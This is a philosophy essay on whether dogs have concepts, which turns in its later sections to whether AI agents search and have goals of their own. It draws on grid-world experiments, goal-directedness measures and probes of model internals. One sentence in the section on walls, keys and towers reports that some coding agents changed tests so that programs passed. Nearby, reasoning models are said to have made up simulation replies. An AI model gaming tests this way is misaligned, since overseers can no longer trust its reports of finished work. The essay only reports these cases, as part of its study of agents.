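Armstrong's reply assumes that we can at least say what the dog's belief is about. Davidson's argument from holism challenges this. He held that to have a belief about a cat, a creature needs endless other true beliefs about cats and related things. It must believe, for instance, that cats are solid objects that last through changes and move by themselves. Without such beliefs, nothing would make its belief one about a cat rather than a mere appearance of a cat. Davidson didn't think behaviour without speech could ever give us adequate grounds for crediting an animal with so many general beliefs.

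No two people share all their background beliefs either. A butcher, a surgeon and a four-year-old know very different things about bones. If a belief were about bones only against one particular background, the three could hardly have beliefs about the same thing. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore treated this as a reason to reject such radical holism. Davidson did allow that there is no fixed list of the beliefs a creature needs, but that makes it hard to see why a dog's fewer beliefs couldn't be enough for it to have some concept.

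A weaker form of the argument does seem right. If an animal dug by the fence every morning but had no expectations about what it would find, and treated a bone, a brick and an old shoe identically, we would have no reason to say that it believed anything about a bone. A real dog, however, treats bones as things that last, that stay where it puts them, that it can chew, and that other dogs will take. It presumably doesn't connect them with skeletons, so if it has a concept of a bone, that concept must be much thinner than ours.

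### Does believing require a concept of belief?

Davidson relied most on a third argument:

1. Whoever has a belief can be surprised to find that things are otherwise.
2. Being surprised means realising that one's belief was false, so it takes the concept of belief.
3. To have that concept is to grasp that there is an objective world, which one can get right or wrong.
4. A creature can grasp this only by comparing its own responses with those of others, and this requires language.
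5. So a creature without language has no beliefs.

Davidson's example was a man who believes there is a coin in his pocket. When he finds the pocket empty, he stops believing this and also realises that he was wrong about the state of his finances.

Davidson called the comparison in the fourth step "triangulation". *Donald Davidson*, a set of lecture notes, illustrates it with two monkeys that scream when they see a lion. In poor light one evening, one monkey responds to a lion as it would to a gazelle. The other sees the lion clearly, so it has an example of a response that doesn't fit its object. A monkey living alone could suffer for such a mistake, but on Davidson's view it could never recognize that it had made one.

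The second step is the weakest. Peter Carruthers argues that surprise needs only a mechanism that detects a conflict between two contents, such as "coin in pocket" and "no coin in pocket". The mechanism then widens the eyes and directs attention to the pocket. It compares what the man believed with what he now sees, but it doesn't have to represent the fact that he believed it.

Roskies asks what Davidson could have meant by "the concept of belief". Perhaps he meant what psychologists test when they ask whether a child understands that somebody else has a false belief. Children pass the standard tests at about four. But two- and three-year-olds already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it would be absurd to deny that they believe anything. If we trust the standard tests, then, children have beliefs before they have the concept of belief. Some researchers claim that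 infants who can't yet speak pass simpler versions. If they are right, the concept of belief doesn't require language. Either way, Davidson's argument loses a premise.

He might have meant something weaker, such as an understanding that the world can differ from how one takes it to be, with surprise as a sign of that understanding. Roskies replies that infants show surprise long before they talk. In Karen Wynn's experiments, five-month-olds saw one toy and then another go behind a screen, and looked longer when the screen dropped to reveal only one. Dogs reacted similarly when the ball did not reappear.

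Davidson could answer that looking longer is not surprise in his sense, because the infant and the dog may be startled without realising that they were wrong. That is a fair point about the experiments, but if surprise includes that realisation, he needs a further reason to think that every believer is capable of it, and if it doesn't, surprise requires no language. Roskies also points out that triangulation doesn't obviously require speech, since the monkeys manage it by watching each other. I think most readers would agree that this argument fails, and the other two only limit what a dog can think.

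### Glock's middle position

Glock (2000), in *Animals, thoughts and concepts*, defends the view that animals can have simple thoughts. He attributes this view, which lies between denying animals all thought and treating their thoughts as much like ours, to common sense and to Ludwig Wittgenstein. Glock finds Davidson's argument about the concept of belief unconvincing. He thinks the arguments about descriptions and networks, and the idea that thoughts involve concepts, show something about how far thought depends on language, but that none of them rules out simple thoughts.

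Wittgenstein remarked that a dog can expect that its master will beat it, but not that he will beat it tomorrow. What a dog can expect depends on what its behaviour can express. A dog can cower when its master picks up a stick, but it is hard to imagine what it could do today to express an expectation about tomorrow in particular. By the same standard, a dog could think that the bone is by the fence, because it can go there and dig, but it couldn't think that it buried the bone on a Tuesday.

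Glock adds that even the simple ascriptions fit awkwardly, because the word "believes" is connected with giving reasons, doubting and changing one's mind in argument, which go well beyond anything a dog does. This seems a better account than Davidson's of what is odd about "The dog believes the bone is by the fence", since it attributes the oddity to our vocabulary without denying that the dog has a thought.

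In a later paper, also called *Animal Minds*, Glock contrasts "differentialists", who see categorical differences between humans and animals, with "assimilationists", who see only gradual ones. His own position combines elements of both. He has since argued that animals can act for reasons. Niederl (2021) explains in *Practical Animal Reasoning* that Glock takes reasons to be facts as the agent perceives them, so a dog needs to be aware only of its surroundings, not its own mind, to have a reason. Like Starzak and Newen, Glock requires an animal to keep its information separate from its wants. A leopard frog is said to snap at any small black spot, hungry or not, whereas a dog can leave a cat alone because it has learned that chasing a tennis ball is as much fun and gets it into less trouble.

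Glock denies that a dog can think of a reason *as* a reason, an ability he ties to answering "Why?" with "Because". Niederl argues that some animals do have this ability by Glock's own criteria for having concepts. Whether a dog has a concept of a bone doesn't depend on who is right, because a creature could think of something as a bone without ever thinking of anything as a reason.

### Conditions that an experiment could check

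In 1999 Colin Allen proposed three conditions for crediting an animal with a concept, none of which mentions language. Applied to bones, they are:

1. The dog systematically tells some bones from some things that aren't bones.
2. It can detect some of its own mistakes in doing so.
3. It gets better at telling them apart because it detects those mistakes.

A rusting nail meets none of these conditions. The pigeons that sorted photographs of trees met the first, but their training didn't test whether they could notice their own mistakes. This second condition is the most important. Allen thinks an animal can notice a mistake only if it can compare its present perception with a standard that represents the world independently of that perception.

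Suppose a dog carries off a plaster bone, bites it twice, drops it and goes back to sniffing about. The next day it sniffs each bone before picking it up. Nobody scolded it or took the plaster away, so it seems to have found the mistake by itself. A sceptic could say the dog has only learned to avoid the unpleasant taste of plaster. A trainer could test this with a decoy the dog likes for another purpose, such as a bone-shaped rubber toy. If the dog rejected the toy when it wanted something to gnaw but picked it up when it wanted a game, taste alone wouldn't explain the rejection.

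Allen offered his conditions as good evidence that an animal has a concept, not as a definition of having one. He compared them to blood on somebody's socks, which is evidence of murder but no part of what murder is. The comparison is not quite convincing, because we know what murder is before we look at the socks, whereas what it would be for a dog to have a concept is in dispute. Anyone who accepts that passing Allen's test is good evidence has already accepted a fairly modest idea of a concept.

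Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels proposed a stricter standard in 2007. They agree that a concept needs a stable representation that doesn't depend on one particular stimulus, but an animal that could only name each object might have that. They also require the animal to separate an object from its properties, so that it can class the same object in more than one way, and to have at least a small network of related properties. To have the concept "red", it should treat red as one colour among others and distinguish an object's colour from its shape. Alex the parrot did something close to this when he answered "What color?" and "What shape?" about a single object.

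For a dog, having a concept of a bone would mean treating the same bone sometimes as something to chew and sometimes as something hidden or something another dog wants. It would also mean treating "hidden" and "in plain view" as alternatives. Many dogs behave as if they do this, but few experiments distinguish between the possible explanations.

### Crary's flexible notion

In *Dogs and Concepts*, Alice Crary (2012) starts from John McDowell's view that having concepts requires an ability to assess reasons. McDowell did not intend to imply that other animals are mindless, but Crary thinks it is hard to see how his view avoids implying this unless we allow a notion of a concept flexible enough to fit the lives of some animals that can't assess reasons.

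Crary's evidence comes largely from people who lived closely with dogs. The philosopher George Pitcher described how his housetrained dog Remus objected to a strange dog staying in the house by walking up to Pitcher's chair and urinating on the rug. Crary sees dogs as occupying partial stages of rational development, with partial forms of freedom. She contrasts this view with that of Richard Rorty, who held that a bright child acquires awareness, concepts and inference all at once at about the age of four, and before then has none of them in even the most primitive form.

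Stories such as Pitcher's are weak evidence about any one dog, since Remus may have been anxious rather than protesting. But Crary also has a reply to Davidson that doesn't depend on them. If she and her dog walk along a street named after John F. Kennedy, it may be true that the dog believes they are on a street, but it is surely false that he believes they are on a street named after an American president. So we can rule out some descriptions of his belief, which Davidson's argument tended to obscure. The example doesn't establish that "street" is the right description, and someone who denied that the dog had any beliefs would reject both descriptions.

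The more we loosen the notion of a concept to fit the dog, the less we also learn about the dog by applying it. For the claim that a dog has a concept of a bone to be informative, Crary needs conditions like Allen's, which a dog could fail to meet.

### A bone under the sofa

The British philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a stricter requirement, called the generality constraint, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Anyone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G must also be able to think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. Evans held that having a thought means using separate abilities, one for thinking of the object and another for thinking of the property, and that these should combine freely.

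Suppose a dog can think of a bone as buried by the fence and of a ball as under the sofa. If these are thoughts in Evans's sense, the dog can also think of the bone as under the sofa and of the ball as buried by the fence. If it can't, then "bone-buried-by-fence" may be a single state with no parts, like the thermostat's "too cold".

It isn't enough for the dog to look under the sofa after seeing a bone go there. It may only remember that something good is under the sofa. A better test would use what the dog already knows about each thing and each place:

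1. Teach the dog how to reach each hiding place, by digging at the fence and by pulling a cord to raise the sofa's cover.
2. Let it learn what each thing is good for, gnawing for the bone and a game for the ball. So far, hide bones only by the fence and balls only under the sofa.
3. Show it a bone going under the sofa for the first time, and a ball going into the ground by the fence.
4. Take it away and let it gnaw other bones until it has had enough. Then let it loose.

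If the dog digs for the ball at the fence and leaves the sofa alone, it has kept track of which thing is in which place, although both pairings are new. A dog that had learned only that both places hold something good would have no reason to prefer the fence, and one that relied on the old pairings would go to the sofa for a ball. Other dogs should get the game first and the bone second, to rule out a simple liking for digging.

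With four things and four places, there are 16 pairings. A dog whose memories have no parts would need a separate state for each pairing, while a dog that combined parts would need only eight, one for each thing and each place, and could cope with a pairing the first time it saw one. Nobody seems to have tested this with dogs. The closest result comes from the name-trained dog that went to the right room.

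Even a dog that passed wouldn't fully meet Evans's constraint, which covers everything the dog can think. Elisabeth Camp has argued that few animals could meet it. The constraint requires that if Fido can think that he is chasing a cat, he can also think that a cat is chasing him, and perhaps he can't. Carruthers replies that the constraint is too strong, and that a concept needs to combine with only some of a creature's other concepts. This seems reasonable, because a dog that could combine any toy with any place in its thoughts would still be using separate parts, even if it could never think of itself as prey.

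A dog might also pass the test by using something like a map. A marker for the bone on its inner map could go beside the fence or under the sofa, and so could a marker for the ball. Such a map allows recombination without sentences. But it is hard to see how it could show that the bone is *either* by the fence *or* under the sofa, or that if the bone is gone, the neighbour's dog took it.

Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, doubts that an animal needs general conceptual abilities to have reasons of its own. She describes animals as occupying "islands of practical rationality". An animal might reason well about food, for example, without being able to use the same skill elsewhere. She still requires that its reasons cohere and that it can make mistakes. On this view, a dog that failed the sofa test could have a reason to dig by the fence, though it would lack a concept of a bone in Evans's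 sense.

### Dogs that know words

Researchers can ask a dog that has learned the names of objects for one that is out of sight. In 2004 Juliane Kaminski, Josep Call and Julia Fischer reported on Rico, a border collie whose owners said he knew the names of more than 200 items. The researchers put items in a separate room so that nobody could give him hints, and he brought back the right one in 37 of 40 trials. They then put a new item among familiar ones and asked for it by a name he had never heard. He chose the new item in seven of ten sessions. Four weeks later, he picked out three of six such items.

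Rico may have worked out, by simple exclusion, that the strange name couldn't belong to any of the things whose names he knew. But Ellen Markman and Maxim Abelev objected that the experiment hadn't ruled out that Rico just liked new things. Paul Bloom raised a doubt that bears more directly on concepts. A child uses "sock" to ask for a sock, to point one out or to say that one is missing, but for Rico the word may have meant only "fetch the sock".

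John Pilley and Alliston Reid addressed Bloom's doubt in 2011 with another border collie, Chaser. Over three years, Pilley taught her the names of 1,022 toys. In regular tests on sets of 20, she never got fewer than 18 right. She also learned commands to take a toy in her mouth or touch it with her paw or nose, and she followed new combinations of these commands with the names of toys. So the name of a toy didn't simply mean "fetch" to her. In a later study, Pilley reported that she could carry one named object to another, and that she distinguished taking the ball to the Frisbee from taking the Frisbee to the ball. Chaser was recombining parts, though in response to somebody else's words.

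Chaser also learned words for kinds. "Ball" covered 116 of her toys and "Frisbee" 26, while "toy" covered everything she was allowed to play with. So the same object could have its own name and also be a ball and a toy. This comes close to meeting Newen and Bartels's requirement that an animal classify one thing in several ways. But Chaser was a single dog, and Pilley trained her for hours a day.

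In 2024, Marianna Boros and colleagues looked for signs of understanding that don't depend on fetching. Eighteen dogs wore electrodes on their heads while they heard their owner name a familiar object. The owner then held up either that object or a different one. Activity at a frontal electrode differed between the two cases from about 200 to 600 milliseconds after the object appeared. In people, a mismatch between a word and what follows it produces a similar effect, called the N400. The difference was greater for words the owners said their dogs knew better, and it didn't depend on how many words a dog knew.

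These dogs seem to have expected a particular object when they heard its name. That is good evidence that a dog can have an inner state that stands for an absent thing, and it comes from a better controlled study than the toy experiments with scent trails. It is weaker evidence that a dog has a concept, because a dog could link the sound "ball" with the look of one ball without thinking of it as belonging to a kind.

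In 2025, Claudia Fugazza and colleagues directly tested whether dogs group objects into kinds. Owners taught a small group of gifted dogs two words, one for toys used for tugging and another for toys used for fetching. The toys in each group didn't look alike. The owners then used new toys for one game or the other, without saying either word. When they later asked for a toy by one of the two words, the dogs chose new toys with the right use more often than chance.

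The dogs were grouping things by use rather than appearance. A chain of associations could explain this, from the word to tugging and from tugging to the toy, but that chain still depends on what the toy is for. The study also bears on Davidson's question about descriptions. If a dog extends a word to a new rope and a new rubber ring, but not to a ball that looks more like the old toys, we have a reason to prefer "thing for tugging" to "thing that looks like this".

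In 2026 Shany Dror and colleagues reported that such dogs can learn names from conversations they only overhear. The owners of ten gifted dogs talked about new toys, either to the dog or to another person while the dog watched. The dogs heard each name for about eight minutes in total, spread over short sessions. Seven of the ten learned the names in both conditions. In another experiment, the owners showed the dogs a toy, put it in a bucket and named it only when it was out of sight. Most of the dogs learned these names too, so they didn't need to see the toy while they heard the word. This is some evidence against the suggestion that a name is just a trained command, because nobody was rewarding the dogs for fetching while they learned the names.

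Dogs like these are rare. In 2021 Fugazza and colleagues reported that a two-year worldwide search had found only six. They spent three months trying to teach those six and 34 ordinary family dogs the names of two toys. All six learned names quickly, but only one of the other 34 did.

We can therefore learn little about ordinary dogs from what gifted dogs can do. But an ordinary dog that fails to learn names may still have concepts. It may sort bones from sticks perfectly well and have trouble only with attaching sounds to them. The brain recordings suggest that some dogs understand more words than they show by fetching, but the owners in that study believed their dogs already knew the words, so those dogs may not have been typical either.

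### Who credits the dog with a concept?

On Davidson's account, the dog has no concept of a bone, and neither did Chaser, because fetching by name is not speaking a language. His reason fails, so his account gives little support to that conclusion. McDowell's verdict has a better basis, because no experiment suggests that a dog can ask itself whether a smell is a good enough reason to dig. If having a concept includes that ability, the dog has no concept of a bone. Brandom's account is harder to apply. Rico came closest of these dogs to using one thing to rule out another when he chose the unfamiliar toy, but he might have chosen it because he liked novelty.

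Glock can credit the dog with the simple thought that the bone is over there, but warns that our word "bone" implies too much. On Crary's account, the dog easily qualifies as having a concept, but partly because the account sets so few definite requirements for having one.

The ordinary dog probably meets Allen's conditions. Dogs tell bones from other things, and in the toy experiments they gave up on an empty hiding place and tried another. But that was a mistake about a place, and Allen requires mistakes about the kind of thing, so an experiment with the plaster bone is still needed. Chaser has a good claim by Newen and Bartels's standard, while the ordinary dog's claim is unproven. Evans's constraint at full strength excludes nearly every animal, but Carruthers's weaker form would admit a dog that passed the sofa test.

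Allen's standard seems the best suited of these to a dog looking for its bone. It requires more than sorting, because the dog must be able to recognize that it has picked up the wrong thing, but it doesn't require the dog to reflect on its reasons. A dog that meets this standard has a concept close to our concept of a bone, perhaps "thing to gnaw and keep". We still don't know how freely most dogs can combine that concept with others.

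## An AI agent carrying out a task

Suppose somebody asks a computer program to find the electricity bill for March and put a copy in a folder called "Tax". The program opens a folder called "Bills", but the March bill isn't there. It searches the whole disk for the name of the electricity company and opens one of the files it finds. That bill is for April, so the program opens another file and copies that one. If the dog was looking for its bone, the program seems to have been looking for the bill.

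Such a program is an AI agent. Its central part is a language model, a network with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A developer has trained this network on an enormous amount of text.

### The loop

A language model takes in a text and works out how probable each possible next word, or piece of a word, is. A small program picks one according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model then runs again on the longer text. A model that did only this could explain how to find a bill, but it couldn't open a folder. An agent can, because its developers have connected the model to other software:

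1. The model receives the user's instruction, a list of the tools it may use and a record of what has happened so far, all as text.
2. It writes some reasoning and then proposes an action, such as a command to search the disk.
3. An ordinary program, separate from the model, carries out the command.
4. That program adds the result to the record, and the model runs again.

The loop ends when the model writes that it has finished, or when it reaches a limit the developers set. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, use the same loop in a simulated world of blocks. The model can reason freely before it writes a command to measure a block or stack one on another, and the simulation then returns the new state of the blocks.

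A single run of the model is more like the top than the dog. The weights stay the same, and the same text always produces the same probabilities. The run stops after a fixed number of calculations, whether or not the answer is good. Training is even more like the top, because a training program repeatedly changes the weights in whatever direction reduces the model's errors, much as gravity moves a marble down the side of a bowl.

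The agent's work resembles a search because of the loop. When the program opens the April bill, the bill's date is added to the text, and the model then proposes opening another file. The loop consists entirely of single runs that each follow fixed rules, but this does not rule out searching. The dog searches too, and its nerve cells follow the laws of physics at every step.

A thermostat also works in a feedback loop, but it measures only temperature and can only open or close a switch. An agent receives text, which can describe almost anything, and it can respond with any of its tools.

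### Walls, keys and towers

Experiments can measure how well agents get round obstacles. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave a fairly small model, GPT-OSS-20B, a map of a grid with walls and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. On the smallest grids, 7 by 7 squares, 97.3% of its moves were the best available, compared with 78.7% on 15 by 15 grids. The figure was 100% on grids without walls and 66.6% in mazes. Rotating a grid, reflecting it or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, so the agent wasn't relying on a habit such as heading for the bottom right-hand corner.

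In another grid, the agent had to fetch a key to open a locked door on the way to the goal. It succeeded in all 100 runs, although fetching the key sometimes meant moving away from the goal, which James's iron filings never do. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door and left the key. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the agent took the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games.

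This comparison is a little like the devaluation test on rats, since the key is useful only when there is a door. If fetching keys were only a habit, the agent should have fetched them about equally often with or without one. The drop from 100% to 17% suggests that it mostly fetched the key to open the door, though the remaining 17% looks more like habit.

However, the agent could see the whole map, so these grids didn't test whether it could change its plan after a surprise. Arghal and colleagues chose visible maps partly because language-model agents, including the most advanced ones they tried, did badly when they could see only part of a grid. For example, the agents kept revisiting squares. Newer models may do better. A dog that doesn't know where its bone is has to cope with this kind of partial view.

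Everitt and colleagues did include surprises. In one of their tasks, the agent had to build two towers of nearly equal height, and each action had a 20% chance of turning into a random one. The simulation also sometimes inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia into its replies. Of the eight models they tested in spring 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to making full use of their abilities. The shortfalls reported for these two were in tasks where they had to measure the blocks themselves, which suggests that the random actions weren't their main problem.

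Most of the models took too few measurements, even though the readings were noisy and the models had been told they could repeat them. They measured a block several times when estimating its height was the whole task, but fewer times when it was the first step of a larger one. Everitt and colleagues also tested models that reason at length before answering. These often made up the simulation's replies instead of waiting for them, which breaks the loop where it most resembles search.

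Agents can also find methods their developers did not want them to use. When told to make a program pass its tests, some coding agents have changed the tests instead of fixing the program.

### Putting a number on it

An agent might fail at a task because it is incapable or because it doesn't use the abilities it has. Everitt and colleagues call only the second a lack of goal-directedness. They test a model on each part of a task separately, work out how well it would do on the whole task if it used those abilities fully, and calculate

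goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

Suppose an agent has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks. A random pair averages 15 cm. Given how accurately the agent can measure, its towers should average 17 cm, but they average 16 cm. Its score is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.5. An agent that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measurements allow, just as a dog with a weak nose can be doing its best to find a bone.

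Everitt and colleagues compared this measure with a simpler test of persistence, which recorded whether agents building a tower of 15 blocks started again after it fell down partway through. They report that their measure agrees with such alternatives. Minsky's tower-building program, Builder, would do well on the tower test.

This method starts from a task that somebody has set. To find out whether a system has a goal in the first place, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's proposal into a calculation. If it is right to ascribe a goal whenever doing so helps to predict behaviour, then one can measure how much it helps. They call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness. It takes three steps:

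1. Choose what counts as the system's decision and what counts as its goal.
2. Work out how a system with that goal would behave at each level of competence. For each level, use the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the competence.
3. Find the level that best predicts what the system really does, and compare its predictions with those of someone who assumes that the system chooses at random.

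For a single choice, the second step gives each option a probability proportional to exp(β × U), where U is how much the option is worth by the standard of the goal and β is the level of competence. If β is zero, the system chooses at random. As β grows, it chooses the best option more and more reliably. The score is then

average of ln(predicted probability of the option chosen) − ln(1/number of options)

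Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons, one worth +1 and the other −1, and presses the better one 90% of the time. The best prediction gives that button a probability of 0.9, which corresponds to a β of ln 3, or about 1.1. The average logarithm is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1, or about −0.325. The score is ln 2 − 0.325, or about 0.37 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). An agent that presses buttons at random scores 0, and one that always presses the better button scores ln 2, or about 0.69.

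The score measures evidence, so it adds up over repeated choices. Ten choices by the 90% agent give about 3.7 nats, so pursuing the reward would typically make its behaviour about 40 times as probable as choosing at random would. An agent that presses the *worse* button 90% of the time also scores 0.37, because it is just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give such an agent a negative score instead.

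They also tested the measure on a simulated agent that had to cross a grid beside a cliff. When they enlarged the goal area, even a perfect agent scored lower for reaching it. More routes now led to success, so success was weaker evidence that the agent had been trying to reach the goal.

### The top gets full marks

The calculation has no step for checking whether what we call a decision is one. Suppose we say that once the top has slowed too much to stay upright, it decides between falling over and standing up, and that its goal is to be as low as possible. It falls every time, so the best prediction gives falling a probability of 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the top scores 0 + ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. That is the highest possible score for a choice between two options, and almost twice what the 90% agent gets.

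MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends heavily on the choice of variables. For example, they note that measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it produces would tell us little. They treat a score as the evidence that a particular set of variables provides, and anyone can object that a slow top never had the option of standing up.

We could try to exclude the top by requiring the system's choice to change when the goal moves. In MacDermott and colleagues' main example, cheese appears at random on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse goes to it. The top does nothing like this, but a ball in the middle of a seesaw does. If the seesaw tips at random, the ball always rolls to the lower side. With lowness as the goal, it scores ln 2, the same as a mouse that always goes to the cheese.

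It would be better to change only the instruction. If the user tells the agent to press the other button, the agent will usually press it, even though the buttons and the agent's weights haven't changed. We can't tell the ball to roll uphill. An engineer can make the torpedo turn away from noise, but only by rewiring it. This difference is real, but the score captures it only if somebody includes the instruction among the variables.

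### In the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system it describes.

One of their cases is a mouse in a grid without any cheese. No strategy would get it cheese, so wandering about is as good as any other, and the mouse scores 0. The dog whose bone a neighbour has taken would also score 0 for getting the bone, even though it is digging in the right place. This is a serious gap in a measure of looking for things. We could instead measure how goal-directed the dog is toward the place, and it would score highly, but that score would have nothing to do with the bone.

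Another problem is how finely to describe a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese or just something to eat, and in a simple grid these goals predict the same movements. Taylor had raised the same problem about the torpedo. An experimenter could distinguish some of these goals by adding a piece of bread to the grid, but Rajcic and Søgaard are right that there will always be finer descriptions to distinguish.

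They also imagine two mice racing for the same cheese. If one turns away, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, so neither mouse's best move can be calculated without the other's. With more possible moves, the calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out. But this is a limit on what people can calculate, and it doesn't show that the mice have no goals. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that failing to measure something is not evidence that it is absent.

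Their cases show that a score means little unless we know which decision, goal and alternatives went into it, but not that the observer decides the result. Once somebody has specified the two buttons and their values, it is a fact about the agent that it scores 0.37 and not 0. Samengo's argument about where to draw a system's boundary had the same limit.

There may also be limits on how an observer can interpret a system. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) ask when we can consistently treat a physical system as an agent. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which an agent tries to collect as much reward as possible but gets only clues about the state of the world. An interpretation assigns beliefs, in the form of probabilities, to each internal state of the system. It is consistent only if each clue moves the system to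 a state whose assigned beliefs are the ones probability theory requires, and the system always does what is best according to its beliefs.

Suppose we interpret a machine's present state as the belief that a bone is equally likely to be by the fence or under the sofa. The machine then receives a scent that is three times as likely if the bone is by the fence as if it is under the sofa. We must interpret its next state as 75% confidence in the fence. If we have already interpreted that state as 40% confidence, our interpretation fails. The beliefs have to be consistent, but they can be false, so the machine could be confident that the bone is by the fence after a neighbour has taken it. Allowing for false beliefs is an advantage over a measure that gives the dog 0.

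Biehl and Virgo define an agent as a system together with an interpretation, so the observer still has a role, but the system's own workings rule out many interpretations. As a test for agency, though, the definition seems both too strict and too generous. It requires perfect reasoning, which would exclude the agent in the maze and probably every dog. It also seems to count the top as an agent if we interpret the top as believing that the world has only one possible state and as caring about nothing, since any behaviour would then be consistent and optimal. Biehl and Virgo offer the definition as one example of what a precise account could look like and don't claim that it describes living things realistically.

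### Reading the agent's map

Arghal and colleagues looked inside the network for the kind of beliefs an observer might otherwise have to guess. They recorded the numbers the model computes as it reads a grid, then trained a much smaller network, called a probe, to predict from those numbers what each square contained. The best probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. Even on the largest grids, it placed the goal, on average, less than two squares from its actual location. It was much worse at locating walls.

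They then compared the agent's moves with the map the probe had recovered. On average, 82.5% of the moves were the best available on that map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were correct on the recovered one. In these cases the agent may have been heading sensibly for a goal it had put in the wrong place, like the dog in Malcolm's story that barks up the wrong tree.

This would be good evidence of error by the agent's own standard if the agent certainly used the map, but there are reasons to doubt that it did. The agent has only four possible moves, and often more than one is correct, so some mistakes would fit a slightly inaccurate map by chance. For all but the two largest grid sizes, the moves also fitted the real grid clearly better than the recovered one. And when Arghal and colleagues altered a single layer of the network at the points where the probe had read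 the map, the agent's moves didn't change. The moves changed only when the researchers altered every layer at once, at certain other points. The probe may have found information that the agent barely uses.

The network also seems to contain rough plans. Before the agent began to reason, another probe predicted its first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The probe predicted the next move alone correctly 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% afterwards. These results are some evidence that the agent has what James required, an idea of the end that helps determine what it does, though only a few steps ahead.

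Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the view that language models have beliefs and goals, but they don't think probes can establish that they do. They imagine discovering that neurons in the shape of Argentina light up whenever a certain person thinks about Aristotle. This wouldn't show that the person was thinking about Argentina. Similarly, a pattern from which researchers can recover a map isn't a map for the agent unless it guides the agent as a map would. So far, the evidence that such patterns guide agents in this way is suggestive at best.

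### The case for saying that the goals are ours

The same agent will look for a bill, a cheap flight or a mistake in a spreadsheet, depending on what somebody asks for. This willingness to take up new goals distinguishes it from the ball, but it is also an obvious reason for thinking that the goals belong to other people. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. An artefact has no ends except those that people impose on it by designing, training or using it.
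2. An end that someone imposes on a thing belongs to the person who imposes it and not to the thing.
3. AI agents are artefacts.
4. So the goals of an AI agent belong to its designers and users.

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, grounds the first premise in Aristotle, who held that a natural thing contains the source of its own characteristic changes and an artefact does not. An oak grows and reproduces because of what it is. A wooden bed can burn because it is wood, not because it is a bed, and people give it its purpose of being slept on. Fourie thinks the same is true of AI systems, however complicated. Silicon conducts electricity by its nature, but it has no natural tendency to answer questions.

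A cruder version of the premise is that a machine can do only what its programmer put into it. Berkich compares this picture to a wind-up toy car whose route depends on notches cut in a plastic disk. He replies that machines can gather information their programmers never had, learn by trial and error, and run on programs that came about through random changes and the removal of failures. The Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity mapped the ground and chose their own routes, so the programmer need not choose the means. This doesn't affect Fourie's point, because the rovers still received their destinations from mission control.

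Baker reached a similar conclusion in 1981 by a different argument. She held that to intend something is to think "I shall do it", which requires a first-person perspective that no machine can have. Berkich answers with a caveman called Thog, who would lose time if he had to think "I shall climb this tree" before escaping from a sabre-toothed tiger. He prefers Davidson's account, on which it is enough that a want and a belief cause the action in the right way. Baker herself later allowed that a dog can reason from its own point of view without any concept of itself. Both the dog and the agent would fail her early requirement, so it can't explain why the dog has goals of its own and the agent lacks them.

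### Evolution gave the dog its goals

The dog likes bones because natural selection made it a meat-eater, not because it chose to. If it is a retriever, breeders also made it keen to fetch. Cappelen and Dever similarly argue that what our perceptual states represent depends on how evolution shaped our senses, which was no more up to us than the meanings of the words we learned. They add that parents often instil interests in their children, and that these are still the children's own.

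This reply defeats the second premise. The breeder wanted a dog that would fetch, and the retriever itself wants to fetch, so a goal can come from someone else and still belong to the animal that has it. A defender of the argument could say that evolution, unlike a designer, has no goals of its own, so the dog's goals can't belong to evolution instead. But the breeder did have a goal, so this defence doesn't cover the retriever.

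The reply shows only that we can't settle whether the agent owns its goals by asking where they came from. A retriever's keenness comes from a breeder's choices, but the retriever also gets hungry and tired, and this may be what makes the keenness its own.

### Training as a kind of selection

Cappelen and Dever also argue that training can give a model aims in much the way that evolution gives a heart its function. Developers can't design a model's billions of weights one by one. The model has no ancestors in the ordinary sense, but it has a history in which some features last and others disappear according to a standard of success. During training, weights that score well largely carry over to the next round, while those that score badly change more. Cappelen and Dever think it would be unacceptably biased toward humans to accept that evolution can create aims but deny that training can.

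The comparison is strongest for those who explain natural functions by the history of selection. Dretske allowed learning to give an inner state its function. Training a model resembles one animal's learning at least as closely as it resembles natural selection, because it mostly adjusts one network instead of choosing among many that reproduce. Anyone who accepts such an account has little reason to exclude training just because it happens in a computer. But the charge of bias is unfair to those who ground goals in self-maintenance. They exclude the model because it does nothing to keep itself in existence, and they would exclude an animal for the same reason.

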